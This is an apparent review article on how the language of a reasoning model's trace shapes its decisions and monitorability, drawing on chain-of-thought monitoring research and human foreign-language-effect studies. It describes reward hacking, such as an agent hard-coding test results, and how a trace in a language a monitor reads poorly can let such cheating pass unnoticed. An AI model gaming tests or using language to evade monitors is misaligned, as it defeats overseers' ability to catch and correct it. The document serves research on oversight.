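# How the language a model reasons in affects its decisions and how well they can be monitored

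## Reasoning traces, their languages and their readers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before it answers. That written thinking is the reasoning trace, or trace for short, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought. A trace is ordinary text, and it can be in English, the language of the person asking, a third language or a mixture. The user often can't choose which. The language matters to researchers who want to know whether a model decides differently when it reasons in Korean rather than English, and to developers, who read traces to catch misbehaviour and need to understand them.

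### From question to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one, the chosen token joins the text, and the next step begins. A reasoning model first fills a stretch of text set apart for thinking, then closes that stretch and writes the answer. With x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer, the probability of the whole output is

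p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Each factor is a product of single-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The trace influences the answer through the second factor, because the model computes the answer from both the question and the trace. If the model interprets an ambiguous word in its legal sense early in the trace, every later token is conditioned on text containing that interpretation, and the answer may change.

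The trace influences the answer more in some cases than in others, and sometimes the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote first. Researchers test for this by altering the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the trace probably had little effect on it.

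*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural reason to expect the trace to matter on hard problems. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which each token passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result that the model works out in the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack has layers must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

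### Three languages in one exchange

Suppose a user asks, in Korean, whether a train that leaves Seoul at nine will reach Busan in time for a noon meeting. The model writes a few lines in English, adding up the train and taxi times, and then replies in Korean that the user will make it. The input and answer languages are Korean, and the reasoning language is English. If the interface shows only the reply, the user cannot tell from the exchange that the model reasoned in English.

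Experiments have to separate the effects of input language and reasoning language. Translating a question from English into Korean may also change the language the model reasons in, so a different answer could come from either change. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, avoids this problem by keeping the question in English and varying only the language of the trace. A condition is matched when the input and reasoning languages are the same and mismatched when they differ.

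It can be hard to control which language a model reasons in. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instructed models to think in a chosen language and also tried to force them to by manipulating the prompt. The models tended strongly toward particular languages, so a test that asks for a Thai trace has to check that the trace is in Thai.

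The reasoning language is only the language of the written trace. The model computes with arrays of numbers, and a trace in Korean doesn't prove that anything in those numbers is specific to Korean.

### Training on outcomes

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual two-stage recipe for a reasoning model. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of long traces, then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the second stage, the model attempts each problem, usually many times. A checker scores the final result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Training then makes the token sequences that led to successful attempts more probable. This is pure outcome-based reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on whether the result is correct and not on how the trace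 is worded.

The trace still changes, because training makes whatever kind of writing tends to precede correct answers more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as a search for the thinking most useful for reaching a high reward. Such a reward does not depend on whether the trace is in English or keeps to one language, and some models finish training with traces that mix languages. Older methods constrained style more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shaped the earlier chat models, people wrote or rated nearly all the material used in this training, and people tend to prefer text they can read.

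### Why monitors read traces

A monitor is a person or, usually, another model that reads a model's traces, its actions or both to detect misbehaviour. Monitors become more necessary as models work as agents that run code, browse the web and handle other people's accounts. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, explains that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review before the harm occurs. The system can block the action or replace it with a safer one.

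Reading a model's trace is useful mostly because intent can appear there before it appears anywhere else. An agent that rewrites a test file may be fixing a bug or rigging the result, and the edit can look much the same either way. Korbak and colleagues collected phrases from real traces such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", along with a case in which a model explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task or scoring to collect a reward it has not earned. They monitored OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks and found that reading its trace could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do the reading, which matters because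 developers would like to oversee a strong, untrusted model with a weaker one that they trust.

Traces can also reveal goals that a model has not yet acted on, and show that a model has recognised that it is being tested. In that case, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

### A useful and fragile source of evidence

The paper by Korbak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, has become the standard statement of the case for reading traces. It gives two reasons to expect traces to be informative. The first, necessity, is that on hard enough tasks the model has to use the trace as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. The second, propensity, is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger reason, because a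 model could lose a habit more easily than it could escape a limit of its architecture.

Neither ground is a guarantee, as the paper points out. Reasoning that passes through the trace may still be impossible to understand, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. The paper considers this unlikely for present models, because training on so much human text makes them strongly tend to use words roughly as people do. A trace could also contain harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones take place in the activations, the numbers inside the network. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning.

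They then list four ways in which readability could be lost:

- More outcome-based reinforcement learning could pull traces away from legible text. Earlier research had already seen language models drift from legible English under such rewards.
- Developers could train the trace directly, for example to be short or inoffensive, and teach the model to write acceptable traces that no longer match how it decides.
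- Pressure could leak in indirectly. The same weights write the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also tidy up the trace.
- New architectures could let models reason at length in their internal numbers and write little or nothing down.

Language is mainly relevant to the first of these, though switching languages is less serious than losing legible text. Anyone who knows Chinese can still read a trace that switches from English to Chinese, but possibly nobody can read one that has decayed into private shorthand.

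The paper recommends that developers measure how well their models can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper recommends trace monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, not as a replacement for any of them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice and adds that, other things being equal, developers should not train traces to "look nice".

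Evidence since then has become more pessimistic. In December 2025 OpenAI still reported that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had done no material damage to monitorability, but warned that these were only two data points. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) then tracked how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their traces look like. Stronger base models did better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase control over the trace. Both measures are imperfect proxies for what a monitor would miss, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible view in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on the AI Security Institute's tests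 of unreleased models. They found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Writers on the subject often call a trace "transparent" and leave it there. Three separate properties hide behind the word.

Legibility is how well a reader, human or machine, can understand the trace as text, so it depends on who is reading. *MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning across languages, makes models reason in the user's own language because users cannot audit a trace they cannot read.

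A trace is faithful to the extent that it states the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses one such test, in which a second model sees a question and the first model's answer and trace, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly altered question. If the second model predicts better with the trace than without it, the trace contains information about how the first model decides.

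Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a stated property of a model's behaviour from what it is shown. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that it depends on both what the model puts out and what the monitor can extract. They score it by multiplying the true positive rate (the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would mislead because it shifts with how often the behaviour occurs. A model that cheats more often in one language than in another could look easier or harder to monitor in that language for that reason alone.

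A trace can easily have some of these three properties and lack others. For example, a model might pick option C on a multiple-choice question, but switch to B when the question includes a note that a professor favours B. Its trace gives sensible arguments for B in fluent English and doesn't mention the professor. The trace is perfectly legible but unfaithful. A monitor would find no evidence in it that the note swayed the model, but could use it to predict very well which option the model is about to choose.

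A coding agent that cannot get its program to pass the tests might write in Thai that it will hard-code the expected results, and then do so. The trace is faithful, and a Thai speaker would understand it. A monitor that reads Thai badly may mistake it for routine debugging, and for that monitor the cheating is not monitorable from the trace. Guan and colleagues make the same point with an output in French. Replacing the monitor with one that reads Thai well could solve the problem without any change to the agent. The hard-coded values also appear in the code, so a monitor that sees the agent's actions as well as its trace could still catch the cheating there.

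Monitors can fail even when the reasoning is in plain English and they have all the information they need. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. In one case, the analysis rested on a false claim about how standard C functions treat a certain character. All three jurors accepted it, while two human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 cases from one of the models under test, the jury gave exactly the right grade to 42% of the analyses. Always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. However, the sample is small and the task is hard.

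In a second experiment, by contrast, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to an authority, much like the professor's note. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the traces were faithful, or even that they had helped the monitor.

A monitor may receive only a summary of the reasoning trace, since some providers don't release the raw text. Li and colleagues note that summarising can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge how confident the reasoning was. A summary written in the user's language could also hide which language the model reasoned in.

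Two questions remain. The first is whether the language of the trace changes what a model concludes, what risks it takes or what it judges to be right. The second is whether training that shifts this language makes the model harder to oversee.

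## How people decide in a foreign language

People sometimes make different choices when they answer a question in a language they learned at school rather than in their native language, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. In the usual experiment, researchers recruit people who share a native language and a later one, then randomly assign each person to read the same problem in one of the two. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference in their choices comes from the language. The researchers control the language of the materials but not the language people think in, so a student who reads a dilemma in French may well work through it in English. These experiments don't test whether language models show a similar effect.

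### Framing a choice as a gain or a loss

People tend to prefer a sure thing when a choice is described as a gain and a gamble when the same choice is described as a loss, which is called the framing effect. *The Foreign-Language Effect* (Keysar, Hayakawa and An, 2012) tested it with a story about a disease that will kill 600,000 people without treatment. Medicine A saves 200,000 of them for certain. Medicine B has one chance in three of saving everyone and two chances in three of saving no one, so the expected number of survivors is 200,000 either way. A second version of the story gives the outcomes as deaths, so that with medicine A, 400,000 people will die. Only the wording differs, so a consistent person should pick the same medicine in both versions.

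The participants were 121 students in Chicago and Raleigh, native English speakers who had started Japanese at about 17. Of those who read the problem in English, 77% took the sure option in the version about lives saved and 47% in the version about deaths. For those who read it in Japanese, the wording made no reliable difference. The pattern was the same in two groups who read a version about jobs rather than lives: 144 students in Korea, who answered in Korean or English, and 103 English speakers studying in Paris, who answered in English or French. Keysar and colleagues also tested directly whether the languages differed, since a gap that is significant in only one language doesn't prove that they do. Across all 368 participants, the size of the framing effect depended on the language (p < 0.001).

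Students who barely understood the text and chose at random would also show no framing effect. To screen for this, the researchers had participants translate the materials back afterwards. They also ran a control experiment with 84 Chicago students who read the jobs problem in Spanish. The share choosing the sure option was 75% in the gain version and 71% in the loss version. In a third version, the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs, while the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving all of them. Only 14% chose the sure option, so these students had clearly understood what they read. But they rated their Spanish at 6.2 out of 10, while the Paris group rated its French at 3.8, so the control is less reassuring about the weaker speakers.

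### Bets that can lose money

Most people turn down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, although the bet favours them. Psychologists attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Keysar and colleagues offered 146 Korean students 18 hypothetical bets with even odds and a positive expected value. Nearly all of the students had also done the framing task. In one bet, a student could win 170,000 won or lose 119,000, an expected gain of 25,500 won (about $25). Students accepted 67% of the bets in English and 57% in Korean. The difference appeared only at high stakes, where people normally show loss aversion.

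In a further experiment, 54 students in Chicago received $15 in cash and decided fifteen times whether to bet $1 on a coin toss. A correct call returned $2.50, so each bet returned $1.25 on average. Students who did the task in Spanish took 71% of the bets, while those who did it in English took 54%. The sample was small, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

All these bets were favorable, so people who took more of them may have been less afraid of losing or more eager to gamble. The betting experiments alone can't separate the two explanations. The Paris students' choices are some evidence against a general appetite for risk, since a large share of those who answered in French chose the sure option.

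### The footbridge and the switch

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) studied the effect in moral decisions using the footbridge dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless the decision-maker pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, the one that produces the best outcome. Refusing fits deontological ethics, which judges an act by rules and duties such as the duty not to kill.

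In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel answered in a native or a foreign language. The share willing to push was 20% in a native language and 33% in a foreign one. The groups varied a lot. None of the Koreans would push in Korean and 7.5% would in English, while among 18 learners of Hebrew the share rose from 10% to 75%. The researchers attributed the 75% to the group's small size. Without that group, the overall rise was from 21% to 31%.

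The second experiment had 725 participants and produced a much larger difference, with 18% choosing to push in their native language and 44% in a foreign one. Some participants were native Spanish speakers with English as their foreign language, and the others were the reverse, to test whether Spanish or English brings its own cultural norms to mind. If Spanish made people more utilitarian, it should do so for both groups. Instead, the difference depended on whether the language was foreign. Native English speakers chose to push more often in Spanish (40% against 18%), and native Spanish speakers did so more often in English (47% against 19%).

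The same people also answered the switch dilemma, in which they can divert the train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In their native language 81% chose to divert it, and in the foreign language 80% did. If the foreign language had confused people into answering at random, both this figure and the footbridge figure would have moved towards 50%. Only the footbridge figure did, so confusion is not a good explanation. Costa and colleagues take the contrast to suggest that a foreign language affects decisions when a dilemma is emotional, though they concede that 81% leaves little room for a rise.

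In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom did the task in the same language. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, but the analysis treated all 725 students as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

### How large the effect is

Later experiments mostly found smaller differences. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) pooled 47 experiments and found that people using a foreign language were more willing to accept harm for a better outcome (38 experiments) and less averse to risk (only nine). *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Białek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) quotes the moral effect from that analysis as g = 0.22, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two language groups.

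A larger pool covers 91 experiments with 13,886 participants, and about four fifths of the experiments used moral dilemmas. People using a foreign language were more likely to choose the unbiased or utilitarian option, with an odds ratio of 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). If 20% of people would push the man in their native language, that ratio means about 25% would push him in a foreign one. The odds ratio in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues was about 3.6. Results across the pooled experiments vary more than chance would explain. The odds ratio in a new experiment should fall between 0.29 and 6.11, so it could show a strong effect, no effect or a reversal.

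The kind of dilemma accounts for some of this variation. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an overall effect of g = 0.23. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the decision-maker harms someone directly. It was 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas such as the switch and 0.12 for judgments of everyday moral conduct, neither reliably different from zero. Impersonal dilemmas did show an effect when participants answered on a graded scale (0.27), but not when they had to say yes or no (0.05), perhaps because a yes-or-no question misses small shifts of opinion. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, casts doubt even on the effect for personal dilemmas, citing a meta-analysis that found it fell below the usual threshold for "small".

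Studies disagree about whether proficiency in the foreign language changes the effect. In the second footbridge experiment, the foreign language raised the share willing to push by 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and by 20 among more proficient ones. *Not all bilinguals are the same*, a meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), found the effect in personal dilemmas and found that it was weaker in people who said they read the foreign language well. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a systematic review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency matters for personal dilemmas and rarely for impersonal ones. But Circi and colleagues found no influence of proficiency, and neither did the pooled analysis of 91 experiments.

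Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Most studies ask people to rate their own language ability, on scales that differ between studies, and a meta-analysis usually has only the average for each sample. Del Maschio, Del Mauro and colleagues (*Foreign to whom?*, 2022) measured age of learning, proficiency and dominance on continuous scales within one group of bilinguals. These affected moral choices in some dilemmas but not all. Similarity between the languages may also matter. Circi and colleagues found that it changed the size of the effect on moral choices, and one experiment found a shift for speakers of Swedish and French but none for speakers of Swedish and Norwegian.

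### Beyond dilemmas and gambles

A foreign language also changes judgments that have no obvious right answer. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of the field, Italians judged hazards such as nuclear power less risky and more beneficial in English than in Italian. Chinese speakers who read about flu or breast cancer in English judged the illnesses less severe. During the pandemic, people in Hong Kong were more willing to get vaccinated when they read about the vaccine in English rather than Chinese, apparently because they trusted the English text more. Weaker emotion has little to do with that case, so it suggests that the term "foreign language effect" covers several mechanisms.

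Some of the changes that a foreign language causes are for the worse. People judge crimes and breaches of social norms less harshly, and they are more accepting of malicious lies. The results on cheating conflict. In experiments where people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report, some studies find less cheating in a foreign language and others find no consistent difference. Follow-up work suggests that the effect depends on how people see cheating. A foreign language increased cheating when people thought cheating would make them look bad, and reduced it when they thought it would make them look clever.

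The effect tends to disappear when a task is mostly numbers or logic. For example, it is often absent when people choose between keeping a sum of money and taking a gamble shown as a pie chart, with no story attached. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) lists studies in which people reading in a foreign language were more susceptible to fake news and to the Moses illusion, where readers overlook a false premise in a question. It is therefore too broad to say that thinking in a foreign language makes people more rational, though the early framing results encouraged that conclusion.

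### Four explanations

Most researchers first looked to emotion to explain the effect, but some findings count against this explanation. Swear words, reprimands and expressions of love produce weaker reactions in a foreign language, including in skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal. If horror stops people from pushing a man to his death, dulling it should make them more willing to push. This would explain why using a foreign language changes judgments in the footbridge dilemma but not in the switch dilemma. However, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that emotion fell in both dilemmas, although only the footbridge judgments changed. The fall in emotion also did not statistically account for that change. In experiments in Italy, people who spoke both Italian and Venetian, a regional language learned in infancy, made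 different decisions in the two languages even though both evoked equally strong emotions.

Another explanation is that people deliberate more in a foreign language because it is harder to read, which interrupts their first impulse. If so, they should score better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In a subgroup tested by Costa and colleagues, 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one problem, compared with 47% of those using their native language, but other studies have found no difference. Reading difficulty could just as easily make people deliberate less, since mental load uses up the resources that deliberation needs. Keysar and colleagues pointed out that mental load makes people more averse to risk, whereas their participants became less averse to it in a foreign language.

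Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that a foreign language gives people weaker access to norms. Children learn norms mostly through their native language, and memories keep some trace of the language in which they were formed. A dilemma in people's native language should therefore bring norms to mind more readily. In additional scenarios, Geipel and colleagues found an effect of language when the proposed action broke a social or moral norm. People also judge malicious lies more acceptable in a foreign language, and white lies less acceptable. General leniency could explain the first shift but not the second. Weaker access to norms predicts both, if social norms favour white lies and oppose malicious ones. The account is less helpful for coin tosses, where it is hard to see what norm is involved.

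Norms and feelings appear to have less influence on people's judgments in a foreign language even when they learned it outside a classroom. Białek and colleagues studied 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania who had picked up Swahili informally. Participants judged a man who sacrificed one person to save five from a wildebeest stampede. They rated him about one point more moral on a ten-point scale when they heard the story in Swahili rather than Chagga. However, the researchers did not measure how well participants knew Swahili or have the translations independently checked.

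The fourth explanation is reduced comprehension. The simplest version, that people don't understand the question, fits badly with the Spanish control experiment and the switch dilemma. In *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, Dias Costa (2026) argues instead that people understand the dilemma but have fewer means of reasoning about it. Saying that five deaths are worse than one takes little more than arithmetic, while explaining why it is wrong to use a person as a means takes concepts and vocabulary that are harder to recall in a second language. This argument fits the findings on proficiency and leads to a distinctive prediction, that people who find the language harder will give less developed moral reasons even when they make the same choice. It does not assume that mental load makes people utilitarian, and Dias Costa cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies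 that found no such overall effect. The proposal is still theoretical, and its prediction needs testing.

### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

Someone who agrees to push the man in the footbridge dilemma may care more about the five lives, or may mind the pushing less. A method called process dissociation separates these explanations by adding a second kind of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as killing one person to save five, the harmful act has the better outcome. In a congruent dilemma, such as killing one person to spare five others minor injuries, the harm isn't justified even if only outcomes count.

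The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm decides with probability D, and the person rejects the act. When neither does, the person accepts it. In a congruent dilemma both motives lead to rejection, and in an incongruent one only aversion to harm does:

p(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

p(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

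Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) leaves D:

U = p(reject | congruent) − p(reject | incongruent)

D = p(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose a group of bilinguals answers both kinds of dilemma, half of them in each language, with these invented results:

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Reject harm, congruent dilemmas | 80% | 70% |
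| Reject harm, incongruent dilemmas | 50% | 50% |
| U (concern for outcomes) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D (aversion to harm) | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In this example, both motives are weaker in the foreign language, but their effects cancel out in incongruent dilemmas. Weaker concern for outcomes makes people less willing to accept the sacrifice, and weaker aversion to harm makes them more willing. Researchers who used only incongruent dilemmas, as the classic experiments did, would therefore see 50% acceptance in both languages and wrongly conclude that language has no effect.

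In a dilemma more like the footbridge, aversion to harm starts very high. If D falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and U from 0.30 to 0.25, rejection in incongruent dilemmas drops from 63% to 52.5%. People in the foreign-language group then care less about outcomes, but they look more utilitarian because more of them choose the sacrifice.

Białek and colleagues explain the pattern across dilemmas in a similar way, using a simpler scale. In an indirect dilemma, such as the switch, aversion to harm and concern for outcomes might each have a strength of 8 out of 10. If a foreign language weakens each by a quarter, both fall to 6 and stay in balance. In a direct dilemma, such as the footbridge, aversion to harm starts at 10 and falls to 7.5, while concern for outcomes again falls from 8 to 6. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, and more people choose the sacrifice. The same uniform weakening would therefore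 explain why choices shift on the footbridge but not at the switch. The cause of the weakening could still be duller emotion or poorer access to norms.

Several experiments broadly support this account. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes follow-up studies in which using a foreign language reduced both deontological and utilitarian inclinations, but reduced deontological ones more. Researchers have also used the CNI model, a related method that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* leaves open whether the pooled effect is tiny because several influences may be masking one another or because the effect of a foreign language might just be small and unreliable.

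### Second thoughts

The newest experiments provide some support for the second interpretation. Hu and colleagues registered their plans in advance and recruited native English speakers in the United States who were fluent in Spanish. Participants read a dilemma, gave the first answer that came to mind, and rated how certain they had felt from 1 to 7, a rating psychologists call the feeling of rightness. They then reread the dilemma, took as long as they liked, and gave a final answer and a second rating.

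In a study by Hu and colleagues with 150 participants and 24 dilemmas, language made no detectable difference to people's choices. The odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.38, which does not rule out an effect as small as the pooled 1.34. But people answering in Spanish took longer, felt less sure of their first answer by about 0.4 points, and had more than twice the odds of reversing it. In both languages, the less right a first answer felt, the longer people reconsidered it and the more often they changed it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a foreign language makes people doubt their first answer and therefore think further. Whether this changes their choice would then depend on how strong the first intuition was, which could explain why experiments on choices disagree. However, 91 people answered in English and only 59 in Spanish, and selective dropout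 could account for some of the difference.

A second study, with 121 participants, used process dissociation. Neither U nor D differed reliably between the languages, though among those who answered in Spanish, the less proficient had a lower D. The earlier differences in the feeling of rightness and in reversals did not recur either. The participants were unusually proficient in Spanish, having started at about age seven on average and rated themselves 5.4 out of 7. The group assigned to Spanish also happened to be more proficient than the other group. Their proficiency and this imbalance may have hidden an effect that weaker speakers would show. First answers still took about 32 seconds in Spanish, compared with 20 in English, and slower responding was the only effect of language found in both studies.

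## Which language a model reasons in, and how well it reasons there

Researchers often find that reasoning models write their traces in English, whatever the language of the question. Requiring a model to write its trace in another language usually makes it less accurate.

### What sets the reasoning language

Training text has the largest influence on which language a model reasons in. Most models learn from more English than any other language, and examples of long reasoning are even more concentrated in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open datasets for training reasoning contain only English. The few that include traces in other languages consist mainly of maths problems. A model trained on this text gives English words a high probability at the start of a trace, even when the question is in Thai. Each English word then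 makes the next one more likely to be English.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) shows how much the language a model reasons in depends on the earliest stage of training. Jinnai fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B on a few Japanese traces, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, all on tasks that called for Japanese. A version first trained on a large amount of Japanese text wrote all its traces in Japanese within a few hundred steps. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior a model already shows occasionally, and the first model almost never reasoned in Japanese. The second model also had extra fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

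Fine-tuning on traces in the target language works faster. In *ReasonXL* (2026), two small models reasoned only in English until the researchers fine-tuned them on traces in German, French, Italian or Spanish, after which over 70% of their traces were in the new language. This training can also override instructions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, a fine-tuned model wrote a non-English trace on all 1,000 test items although it was instructed to reason in English. After retraining on examples whose traces matched the language of the question, the model reasoned in Greek on 98% of Greek questions and in English on all the English ones.

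The language of the question also has some influence on which language a model reasons in. Jinnai found Japanese characters in 33% to 43% of the original Qwen model's traces on Japanese tasks and in none on English tasks. A trace counted if it contained even one Japanese character, so some of these traces may be in English and quote the question.

Someone who wants a model to reason in a particular language can ask it to ("Please think in French") or write the first words of its reasoning trace in that language. For example, a researcher might start the trace with the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French", which makes more French the most likely continuation. Users of a chat service usually can't write into the trace, so only the provider can use the second method.

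### How often models comply

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, compared the two methods on XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 maths and science questions in eleven languages. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Four of the six came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had fine-tuned smaller models on traces from its large reasoning model R1. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, gave these results:

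| | Trace in requested language, instruction only | Trace in requested language, first words supplied | Correct answers, instruction only | Correct answers, first words supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Grade-school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

The averages include cases where the requested reasoning language differed from the language of the question, such as a French question with a request to think in German. When the two languages matched, the model reasoned in the requested language on about two thirds of the competition problems.

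When the model was given French competition problems and told to think in French, 97% of its traces were in English. When it was given Japanese problems and told to think in Japanese, 80% were in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. But it reasoned in Bengali, Telugu and Russian almost every time when the question and instruction were both in that language, so compliance did not depend only on how common a language is. Even the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same trouble with French.

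Later tests found a similar gap between asking a model to reason in a language and supplying the first words of its reasoning in that language. Zhao and colleagues gave general-knowledge questions to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series. With an instruction, 10% of the text in its traces was in the right language when that language was French, and 1% when it was Bengali. Supplying the first words raised these figures to 93% and 91%. Mofakhami and colleagues tested a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, and found that an instruction to think in the language of the prompt had little effect. The share of traces in that language rose from 31% to 34% on grade-school maths and stayed at 0.2% on harder maths.

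Larger models can be better at following instructions about language. In *x1* (2026), Qwen3 models followed them in Swahili 26% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 50% with 14 billion and 64% with 32 billion. Training a model to reason in the user's language helps more. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, that did so in over 93% of traces on each of six benchmarks, which together covered 60 languages. But Mistral's Magistral, a larger model also trained to match the user's language, did so 72% of the time in languages with the most web text and 5% in those with the least. All these studies use open-weight models, most of them small, so the leading commercial systems may comply more often.

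A model may follow an instruction to reason in a particular language on easy questions but not on harder ones. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models to think and answer in the language of the question on maths problems at four levels of difficulty. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters reasoned in Bengali on 98% of the easiest Bengali problems and on under 2% at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 51%, although the problems were harder. In Swahili, compliance fell from 90% to 2% while accuracy rose from 5% to 36%. Most likely, the model solved more problems because it had gone back to a language it reasons in better.

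### Separating understanding from reasoning

A model that answers a Telugu question wrongly may have misunderstood the question or reasoned badly in Telugu. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated these two causes by comparing three conditions. In the first, the question and the reasoning trace are both in English. In the second, the question is in another language but the trace is still in English, so any loss of accuracy comes from misunderstanding the question. In the third, the trace is also in the question's language, and any further loss comes from reasoning in that language.

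They used nine languages besides English: Chinese, French, Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai, Latvian, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. To set the reasoning language, they supplied the opening words of the trace along with instructions. They used two maths benchmarks and one of general knowledge. On the harder maths benchmark, 60 competition problems that each model attempted five times, two large models gave these average scores:

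| | English question, English trace | Other language, English trace | Other language, trace in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.3% | 52.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.7% | 65.5% | 24.7% |

Both models lost about 4 percentage points from having to understand another language. Reasoning in it cost a further 28 and 41 points.

Part of the loss comes from the scoring, because Barua and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless at least 90% of the text was in the required language. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 6% in Japanese, but just a quarter of its responses passed that check, since it often switched to Chinese. In most other languages it passed over 80% of the time, so the rule can't explain the whole gap. Most of the responses that switched language also had wrong answers.

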